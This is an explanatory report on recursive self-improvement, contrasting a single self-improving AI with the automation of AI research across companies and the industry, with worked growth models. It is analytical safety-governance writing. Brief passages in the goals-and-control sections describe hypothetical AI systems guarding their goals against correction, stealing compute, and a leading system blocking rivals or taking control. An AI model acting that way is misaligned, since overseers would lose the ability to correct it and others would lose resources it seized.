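# Single-model self-improvement and industry-wide automation of AI research: which one AI safety frameworks describe

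## How AI is made, and three things that could be said to improve

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems better. It includes the ideas, code, experiments, training data, training runs and evaluation behind each new model. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, under varying degrees of direction, which researchers call AI R&D automation. If better AI does better research, and that research produces better AI, each improvement could lead to another. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a process in 1965, arguing that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), and in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in that phrase is.

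The thing that improves could be a single AI system, the research organisation of one company, or the whole industry. Large AI developers have published policies that call for stronger safeguards once AI can do or speed up enough AI research. Anyone who writes or applies such a policy has to know which of these to watch.

### Models, weights, scaffolds and frameworks

This report is about general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a training algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The weights remain when training ends, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model, run a thousand copies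 of it, or train it further.

Training begins with pre-training, in which the network learns from a very large body of text and other data. In post-training, the developer then makes the network useful, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. By early 2026, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the same report, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, rather than from larger models alone.

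A model by itself only turns an input into an output. To do research, it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), an ordinary program that gives the model tools such as a command line, stores its notes, and feeds the result of each action back to it so that it can take the next one. A model working in a scaffold is an agent. The scaffold is much easier to change than the model's weights, because rewriting it only requires editing code, while changing the weights requires a training run, often on many expensive chips. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold may work much better with the same weights.

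A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it does when they appear. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability or effect that call for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's weights. Thresholds for biological weapons or cyberattacks mainly concern what outsiders might do with a model, while those for AI R&D, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each word differently, concern in large part what the developer does with it. Internal deployment is therefore important, because companies often use a new model in their own research before they release it.

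### From a question to a trained model

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI R&D between two jobs that overlap in practice. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, build simulated environments and collect data.

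*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a more detailed breakdown, listing more than sixty tasks in six categories. Its title refers to O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage, such as pre-training and post-training, but decided against it because tasks like writing experiment code occur in every stage.

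A research team has more ideas than it can test, so someone first decides which question deserves an experiment and how large the experiment may be. The team then designs the experiment (what to vary, what to compare it with, which result would count as success) and writes the code. For running the experiment, Epoch AI's list includes monitoring training runs, catching problems as they emerge, fixing failing runs and keeping large clusters of chips working.

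Computing power, or compute, limits how often anyone can repeat this cycle. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) separates three ingredients of progress: compute, data and research work. AI assistance speeds up the research work but does not by itself supply more chips or data, and every new experiment draws on the same limited stock of compute.

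Teams try ideas on small models first and use only the best in a large training run. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, models the research process and splits the difficulty of judging results into two parts. "Transfer" is the share of a small-scale gain that survives at large scale. "Validity" is how well the measured score tracks what the researchers wanted, such as a model that is more useful in real work. Researchers call skill at these judgments "taste". An experiment gives fairly quick feedback on transfer, but validity may become clear only after people have used the system for some time.

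The ideas that survive go into a full training run. Developers then test the model's abilities with standard tests, and the largest developers also test for dangerous capabilities. Toner and colleagues describe "LLM-as-a-judge", a technique in which a language model grades outputs that a person once had to assess; developers use it at very large scale to filter training data and mark solutions.

Automation can be far along at one step and barely begun at another, so Epoch AI rates each task separately, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement). At 2, a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves. Epoch AI says the ratings are subjective. The list also describes how people do research now. AI systems might progress in quite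 different ways and may not need some of the listed tasks, such as writing a memo to summarize an experiment for colleagues.

In autumn 2026, people generally directed AI research and AI agents carried out parts of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a government introduction to the subject published on 30 November, reports that agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour at the company, where agents can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people decide what to study and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

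### One system, one company, one industry

Suppose someone finds a training method that produces an equally good model with 20 percent less compute. On a fixed budget, a developer can then do 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many training runs, or use the saved compute to train a larger model. What has improved, and who or what will find the next such method?

In the first case, a single AI agent has access to its own training code. The agent proposes a new method, tests it on a small copy of itself, finds that it works and uses it to train a new version of its own weights. The new version replaces the old one and starts looking for the next change. This is single-system self-improvement, in which one AI system changes its own code, weights or tools and uses the improved version to make the next change. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of such methods, defines recursive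 self-improvement (RSI) similarly: the system helps modify itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system in later work, including further improvement. If engineers instead use the method to train an unrelated model, the agent has made a useful discovery but has not improved itself.

A company could use the same method. Researchers ask a group of agents to try forty variations of the training procedure. The agents write the code and run small tests, another model grades the results, and the researchers choose two variations for a larger test because they don't have compute for more. One still works in the larger test, so engineers build it into the training run of the company's next model. Some months later that model joins the research, where it writes better code and perhaps suggests better experiments. The organisation as a whole, including its staff, models, software, chips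 and know-how, has become better at research. No system has rewritten itself, and the model that proposed the variation, the one that graded it and the one trained with it can all be different.

At this level, the size of the workforce matters as much as the skill of any one member. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI R&D, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Because AI systems can run as many parallel copies, automation could add the equivalent of millions more. A software feedback loop occurs when better AI does more research on algorithms and so produces better AI, without additional hardware. Companies also do other work that affects how fast research can go. Toner and colleagues mention raising money, hiring, and buying or renting hardware.

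The method may spread beyond the company that developed it. Its inventors publish it, one of them takes a job at a rival, or the rival works it out from a released model. The rival combines it with a better way of filtering data and gets a larger saving than the first company did. A university group explains why the combination works, a toolmaker adds it to standard software, and within a year the first company is using a version it did not develop. This spread of methods, models and staff between developers is called diffusion. In this example, the industry has improved through a loop that spans several organisations, none of which needs to contain all of it.

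All three stories could be true of the same 20 percent, since systems are part of companies and companies are part of an industry, but checking each one requires different evidence. For the single system, an observer would compare the agent before and after it changed itself, and check whether the later version finds improvements more easily. For the company, the observer would look at how much of the research its AI systems do and how fast its models are getting better. For the industry, the observer would follow the best models from all developers and how long a method takes to spread between them.

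### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for all of this. The AI Security Institute defines AI R&D automation as the growing delegation of research work to AI, and RSI as the extreme case, in which the process is fully automated and needs no human intervention. This definition depends only on how much people still have to do, so it applies whether one system does the work or ten thousand, and whether or not any of them alters itself.

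The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project of the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a process in which an AI system becomes able to rework its own architecture, training or code, the changes make it significantly more capable, and the improved version makes the next changes. This definition does not exclude human involvement. It describes a single system, but in the same description the project expects RSI to arrive gradually, through better models, better tools and better ways of connecting agents to one another, which sounds more like a company's whole research operation than a single program.

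The two definitions can give different results for the same case. If an agent improves its own training process but a researcher must approve each new version before it starts work, the second definition can apply but the first does not. If a large group of AI systems designs and trains a new model with no human help, the process meets the first definition, but it meets the second only if a successor with a different design still counts as the system's "own" architecture.

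The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2026 that people use the term RSI for anything from a closed loop to almost any use of AI in building AI. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, written for the news site Axios, defines RSI as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance, so the definition requires both a single system and no human involvement. The newsletter Noahpinion, by contrast, applied the term in August 2026 to "the use of AI to design better AI", which would include an engineer asking a chatbot to fix a bug in training code.

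Some writers give the "self" in recursive self-improvement (RSI) very little weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how human-level AI might lead to superhuman AI, describes RSI as AI helping with its own research and development, and adds that "self" means only that the process refers back to itself. It counts improvement through data and through the division of labour among many agents, as well as changes to code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that recursive improvement does not imply one AI rewriting itself, since the loop can run through agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together.

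The word "recursive" causes as much trouble. The 20 percent saving makes models cheaper, but not necessarily better at research. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy based on this difference. Weak RSI improves performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, while strong RSI improves the ability to improve. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) instead compares two effects. A gain in AI research ability raises future research productivity, but further progress also gets harder as the easier discoveries run out. Self-amplifying RSI begins when the first effect outweighs the second, whatever level of intelligence the AI has reached. Neither scheme depends on whether people are still involved in the process.

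*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, found terms such as "self-refining", "self-rewarding" and "self-evolving" so unclear that it proposed classifying the work by what improves and how close the process is to a closed loop. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes finer distinctions, separating six things: delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating the whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. In Narayanan's view, evidence for one does not establish the next.

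These differences explain part of the dispute over whether RSI has already begun. Linch wrote in November 2026 that it had reached its "early-to-middle stages" because current AI already speeds up the making of future AI. Eleven days later, the AI Security Institute wrote that people still set research priorities and judge results, which by its definition means that RSI has not arrived. Linch and the institute agree that AI is doing a growing part of the research.

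## The view that one system improves itself

### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) makes the classic case for a single self-improving system. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would do it better than people do. Since people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could design one better than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

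The definition supports the first step but doesn't determine how large the later steps are. Suppose the first machine's successor is 10 points better on some scale of ability, the next adds 5 points, and the next 2.5. If this pattern continues, every machine designs a better one forever, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the missing premise the "proportionality thesis," a term the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The thesis is that if one system is more intelligent than another by some amount, the systems it can design are more intelligent by the same amount.

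Good also needed a reason to expect anyone to build the first machine. A critic had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with ordinary human intelligence would be pointless, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost would buy ultraintelligence. That figure is a guess, and it rests on the large assumption that the distance from human to superhuman ability is short. Good (1962) had made a similar assumption in *The Scientist Speculates*, starting from a machine as intelligent as a small lizard. People could probably build one with the potential of a baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton" for a little more. They would then educate it, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

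In most of Good's account, the machine designs a successor. Good also considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. In both cases, one machine has all the design skill that matters.

### Seed AI and reinvested thinking

Good started with a machine that already surpassed every human. Yudkowsky thinks the process needs far less. His version starts with a "seed AI", a program that may have modest abilities overall but understands its own design well enough to improve it. It might gain that understanding through a breakthrough by its researchers, or because someone with money ran existing algorithms on far more computing power than anyone had tried.

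Yudkowsky calls the central quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains when it uses what it has to improve itself. Farming, science and computers all made later discoveries easier, but nobody could use those gains to get a bigger brain or faster neurons. An AI system could use its gains to get a larger network, faster processors or better algorithms.

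To show why the size of the return matters, Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads to an average of *k* new neutrons. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at *k* = 1.0006 and doubled its output only every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out at once, the same *k* would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. The speed of a self-improving process likewise depends on both how much each round gains and how long it takes. Yudkowsky offers the reactor only as a simple case of feedback, not as evidence about AI.

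If returns on effort are low, self-improvement soon stalls. Suppose ability grows with the logarithm of effort, so that ten times the effort adds one point. An effort of 1,000 units then gives 3 points. If those 3 points add 3 units of effort, the new total of 1,003 units gives 3.0013 points, and further rounds add almost nothing. Chess programs partly support this view, since exponentially more computing power has produced only linear gains in playing strength. Yudkowsky points out, however, that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware.

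If *k* is slightly above 1, AI would add to the growth of an economy in which no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to the economist Robin Hanson, whom he debated on the question in 2008. If *k* is well above 1 and rounds are short, one system would get far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each improvement in the brain were much harder than the last. Selection also had no foresight and applied a fairly steady pressure from outside. If such a process could keep improving brains, one that becomes more skilled as it goes should speed up. Yudkowsky adds that human thinking leaves a lot of room for improvement, since most people cannot multiply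 two three-digit numbers in their heads.

The fossil comparison is rough, as Yudkowsky admits, and evolving a brain almost certainly differs in difficulty from engineering an AI system. At most, the comparison is evidence against one way self-improvement could stall, in which each increase in intelligence near the human level takes many times more work than the one before.

Yudkowsky also expects that a self-improving mind would either get stuck without outside help or start to improve rapidly, and that only a narrow range of systems would improve slowly and steadily on their own. Steady progress at an AI company doesn't test this prediction, because the company's staff keep helping and its stock of chips keeps growing.

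The argument depends heavily on short rounds of improvement. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in one year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. Reinvested every hour for a year, the second grows about 6,300-fold. A system with that choice would rewrite its software before it built a chip factory, so Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't depend on new factories or further improvements in chips. An agent can edit its scaffold within an hour, but a large training run takes much longer, so today only part of the system can be improved in the shortest rounds.

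### The Gödel machine

Neither Good nor Yudkowsky specifies how a program would determine whether a change to itself was an improvement. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes that the program change itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The machines are named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

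A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which need not be very good. It also has a set of axioms, formal statements that describe its hardware, its own code and what its designers know about its surroundings, and a utility function, a formula that scores how well it is doing. Another part of the program, the proof searcher, looks for useful changes. *2006* (2007), a survey of the history of AI, describes the search as generating pairs, each with a program that would rewrite the machine and a candidate proof that the rewrite raises utility. When the searcher finds a pair whose proof is valid, the machine runs the program, which can rewrite any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

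Besides showing an immediate benefit, the proof must show that making the change now is better than continuing to search for another one. Schmidhuber calls each rewrite "globally optimal" because the machine cannot make a small improvement when it could prove that waiting would be better.

This is a precise account of single-system self-improvement, but proof is a demanding standard. Researchers test a training method like the one in the earlier example, which saves 20 percent of the compute, at increasing scale, but they don't prove that it will work. A Gödel machine could adopt the method only after deriving from its axioms that the change would raise expected utility, and nobody has axioms that describe the training of a large neural network well enough to make this easy. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007)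 contains the reply that where no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. That is a fair point about proofs, but engineers routinely adopt changes because they did well in tests.

### Bostrom's formula and the crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reduces the question of speed to a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

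*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, describes optimisation power as the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance as how hard it is for that effort to make the system smarter. The effort can come from the system itself, from the project that runs it and from the rest of the world. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system's own effort exceeds all the outside effort.

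Bostrom gives no units, so the following numbers are only an illustration. A system starts with 2 points of ability and contributes one unit of effort per point in each round. People outside the system contribute 8 units per round. At first, 10 units of effort raise the system's ability by one point, so it gains (8 + 2)/10 = 1 point in the first round and reaches 3.

If recalcitrance stays at 10, the next gain is (8 + 3)/10 = 1.1 points, then 1.21, and every later gain is 10 percent larger than the one before. If recalcitrance is instead always five times the system's current level, it is still 10 in the first round but rises to 15 in the second, when the gain falls to 11/15, or about 0.73 points. The table also shows what happens if people do all the work.

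| Rounds completed | People only, constant recalcitrance | With the system's help, constant recalcitrance | With the system's help, rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 17.9 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 18 | 59.3 | 11.4 |
| 30 | 26 | 166.5 | 14.7 |

The system reaches the crossover when its ability passes 8. This happens in the fifth round with constant recalcitrance and in the eleventh with rising recalcitrance. In the rising case, growth keeps slowing after the crossover, approaching 0.2 points per round, even though the system is by then doing most of the work of improving itself.

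Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, derives the general result that growth is exponential if the system's effort grows in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance is constant. If recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, growth is linear and there is no explosion. Benthall wrongly claims that Bostrom never considers rising recalcitrance. Bostrom discusses diminishing returns in several places, but expects recalcitrance to be low around the point where a machine reaches human level.

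Bostrom also works out a case in which recalcitrance falls as the system improves. Outside effort doubles the system's ability every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and 18 months after the crossover the formula gives infinite intelligence. Physical limits would stop the growth well before then, but the example shows how much its speed depends on the shape of the recalcitrance curve.

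Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, turn that dependence into a test. They suppose the rate of improvement grows as some power *p* of ability. Growth becomes infinite in finite time if *p* stays above 1, and cannot do so if *p* is 1 or less and the other factors stay bounded. Well past the crossover, Bostrom's falling case has *p* = 2, constant recalcitrance has *p* = 1, and the rising case in the table has *p* close to 0. The test is therefore whether a 10 percent gain in ability brings more than a 10 percent gain in the rate of improvement. Applying it requires a good scale for ability, which is hard to find.

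Some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance look weaker now. He argued that a system reaching human level could quickly read a library's worth of text it had never seen, and that its owners could buy it far more hardware. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* asked why a project would not have used these resources before reaching human level. Developers have since used both, through pre-training and heavy spending on compute. Better algorithms could still bring rapid gains, and Bostrom thought it hard to predict how difficult they would be to find.

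The crossover may also be further off than it sounds. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 percent faster. Google's employees use the search engine too, but if they spend 0.5 percent of their working time on it, they save only 0.05 percent of their working time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback becomes strong only when a product does a large part of the work of improving it.

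### What has to be true of the system

An AI agent that writes most of a company's code plays a much larger role in its own development than a search engine plays in its. But to keep improving itself, a single system needs every skill the work requires, from writing code to judging which gains in small experiments will hold at full scale. A system that excels at everything except that judgement still has to wait for someone who is better at it.

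For self-improvement to continue, each version of the system must also pass its gains on to the next. An agent that improves its scaffold can do this by saving a file. Retraining is less dependable, because a new version might score better in mathematics but be worse at choosing experiments, and so be less able to improve its successor. A Gödel machine guards against this by rewriting itself only when it can prove that the change raises its expected utility, and a change that harmed its later work would not raise it.

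The view also requires that outside inputs such as chips, data and experiments not hold the process back. Suppose one round of improvement takes ten days, two for thinking and coding and eight for running experiments. A system that thinks a thousand times faster would still need just over eight days. *Superintelligence 6* attributes a similar objection to the writer Kevin Kelly, who argues that slower processes would soon limit the gains from faster thought.

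Benthall makes a related argument about prediction, a skill that most intelligent work requires. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions before it has seen any evidence. Further improvement requires better data, which the system has to collect from the world. The argument treats a mind as an ideal statistical reasoner. Real AI systems are far from exact calculation, so they may have a lot of room to improve before they reach these limits. Benthall accepts that the argument is not decisive.

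Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent system would look for ways around its dependence on outside inputs, whereas a uranium pile does not resist a control rod. An AI system short of computing power could use what it has more efficiently, earn money to rent more, or steal it. It might also find ideas that need fewer experiments. How far this would go is an empirical question. The strongest form of the single-system view requires software improvements alone to carry the system a long way before it needs anything that takes months to build.

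### Many copies of one designer

Designing an AI system today takes thousands of people, none of whom could do all of the work alone. This is a reason to doubt that a single AI system could.

Defenders of the view can reply that an AI system's owner can copy it onto any suitable hardware, and that each copy starts with everything the original knows. Bostrom adds that copies could exchange memories directly, and that a group of copies with the same goal would avoid many of the conflicts and misunderstandings that slow down human organisations. A single model can also have learned from the literature of every field involved, while a company has to hire a chip specialist, a statistician and a software engineer and get them to communicate.

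Yudkowsky puts less weight on the number of minds. Ten chimpanzees can't replace one human researcher, and Garry Kasparov won a chess match against a team that anyone in the world could join. If computing power can produce better minds as well as more minds, Yudkowsky expects better minds to be the better use of it. Companies add people partly because they can't hire a researcher with a brain three times the usual size.

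The reply answers the point about skills, but it also broadens what counts as a single system. Yudkowsky uses "agency" to include well-coordinated groups, and Bostrom treats designing a successor as equivalent to improving oneself. A thousand copies that divide up the work, test one another's ideas and train a new model look much like a research department. They still count as one system in the sense that matters to Bostrom and Yudkowsky if they share goals and act together. Copies also need chips, and the chips running them are unavailable for experiments.

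### Goals and control

If one system could get far ahead of everyone else, its goals would matter a great deal. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the passage but stops just before that condition, and his report only briefly summarizes the problem of AI goals, which he treats as a separate subject. The concern predates Good's 1965 paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage.

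Yudkowsky gives two reasons why ability alone would not make a system safe. A very capable system could have almost any goal, including a pointless one such as making as many paperclips as possible. Most goals are also easier to achieve with more resources and more intelligence, so systems with quite different goals would tend to seek both. A system would also tend to protect its goal when it rewrote itself, because a version with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. People would therefore have to get the goal right before self-improvement started, or keep the ability to correct it.

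Rapid self-improvement makes late correction harder because outside institutions have little time to respond. Bostrom imagines two projects, one six months ahead of the other. Each needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach a system far more intelligent than humanity. When the leader finishes, its rival is still three months short of the crossover. The leading system, or whoever controls it, might then be able to stop the rival from catching up, so a modest lead could decide the outcome.

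On this view, it matters whether a system can change its own weights or code, obtain computing power and continue without human approval, and whether its goals survive each change. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure whether goals survived as a small language model went through up to 20 rounds of improvement on each of 189 tasks. Their "Goal Drift Index" tracks changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of the model's answers. Quality rose by 18.3 percent on coding tasks but only 3.8 percent on truthfulness tasks, where the researchers also counted 170 violations of their rules, more than half of them fabrications. The index can detect a change in behaviour, but it would not detect a new goal if the system still gave the same answers.

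## The view that AI takes over the work of research teams

### The research organisation as the thing that improves

On this view, a company's research organisation improves as AI takes over its work piece by piece, including routines such as reviewing code and choosing which idea gets the next large training run. No single person or AI system needs to have all the skills.

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, makes this argument from inside an AI company. It compares the work to a career in which a new employee fixes a broken button, a more experienced one works out why a network is slow, and a senior one decides what the team should build next. Anthropic's model Claude now writes most of the company's code and carries out well-specified experiments at least as well as skilled people, but is still much worse at choosing goals.

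Anthropic thinks progress would speed up even if that gap never closed. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and agents do this work well. If people do only the few percent of the work that sets direction and agents do the rest, each person can steer far more research.

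That would speed up the company's progress, but wouldn't by itself keep it accelerating. If every researcher directs ten times as much work, progress might become ten times as fast and then stay at that speed. For the gains to compound, the better models the research produces have to increase the amount of research again, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The software feedback loop

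*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes the software feedback loop from two slower loops, in which AI improves chip technology or produces more chips. The software loop is faster because a company can put a better model to work almost immediately, while a new chip factory takes years to build. GovAI examines whether the software loop alone could cause an intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who co-wrote GovAI's analysis, had raised this question in a 2025 paper.

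GovAI begins its case by estimating how many AI researchers OpenAI could run. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) per day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or roughly one researcher's working day. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though GovAI says this could be about ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that a model as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than current models, and that OpenAI would stop serving its customers.

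To see what such a workforce would do to the pace of progress, let *S* be the quality of the company's software and *E* its research effort. GovAI's equation, with *S* in place of its *A*, is:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of *S* = *E*^λ · *S*^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes software improve 52 percent faster. The speed does not double because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces 29 percent slower growth once the software is twice as good.

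While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it, GovAI assumes that *E* grows in proportion to *S*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing *E* with a constant times *S* gives:

growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(λ−β)

Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is above 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2. Doubling *S* then raises the growth rate by 52 percent through extra effort and lowers it by 29 percent because new ideas are harder to find, for a net gain of 7 percent. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, *r* is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 7 percent.

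In each case in the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, GovAI's figure for how quickly software improvements have recently been doubling training efficiency. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. The last row uses the average of the estimates GovAI relies on.

| λ | β | *r* | Length of tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8.4 months | 63 months |
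| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 months | 34 months |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.4 months | 18 months |

*r* determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how much it speeds up with each doubling. In the *r* = 1.2 case, progress takes about five years to become ten times as fast, and the software would have to be ten billion times better by then. With GovAI's averages, the same acceleration takes about a year and a half and requires a 360-fold improvement. Software must eventually run into physical limits, so a company with *r* only slightly above 1 might run out of possible improvements before the acceleration became dramatic.

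Other papers write the same condition differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), for example, uses *r* for 1 + λ − β, which gives the two worked cases values of 1.1 and 0.9 instead of 1.2 and 0.8. The threshold is 1 in both versions, but the other values are not interchangeable.

### How large the return is

GovAI takes its values of *r* from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all of which would mean acceleration. But the 90 percent ranges are much wider, and in two of the three areas they extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38.

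The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6. Duplicated work should keep that figure below two, which is why Ord's account of the equation limits λ to 1. One likely explanation is that growth in computing power caused some of the progress over the same years. GovAI acknowledges that this would make *r* look too high. The estimates of *r* could also be too low, since most leave out gains from post-training and better scaffolds.

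Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a version of the condition that does not require full automation. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Raising a model's score by one point requires algorithms that are about 15 percent better. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 percent more research input brings about 1 percent better algorithms. A model that is one point better therefore has to make research at least 15 percent more productive to produce the next point. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9 percent and rising.

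On those numbers, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. But they also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would already have passed it. The calculation is more useful for showing what companies should measure than for deciding whether an acceleration has begun.

### Work that does not speed up

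Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and agents can do 80 of those hours of work ten times faster. The agents finish in 8 hours, but people still need 20 hours for the rest, so the project takes 28 hours and runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents needed no time, the project would still take 20 hours, which is only five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which holds that the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole can run.

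A researcher can direct a second project while agents work on the first, which brings the team's output closer to five times its old level. Output can't exceed five times that level unless the human part of the work shrinks. At Anthropic, for example, human code review became a bottleneck when agents began to write much more code, and the company now also has an automated reviewer that reads each proposed change.

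*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a growth model. In the model, better technology lets the same chips supply more research work and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the 100-hour project, making the agents a hundred times faster instead of ten raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. Keeping their speed at ten but giving them half of the people's remaining work raises it to 5.3.

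The hardest work to hand over may be deciding what to try next. To test how well models do this, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Models were given only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. A copy of Claude that was shown how the session ended then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 was judged better 51 percent of the time, and its best model of April 2026 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. The newer models are better at avoiding some human mistakes, but they do not yet match good human judgement.

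Some parts of the software may also improve much less than others. Suppose a training process has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that stage, the whole process can never become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

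### Whether experiments set the pace

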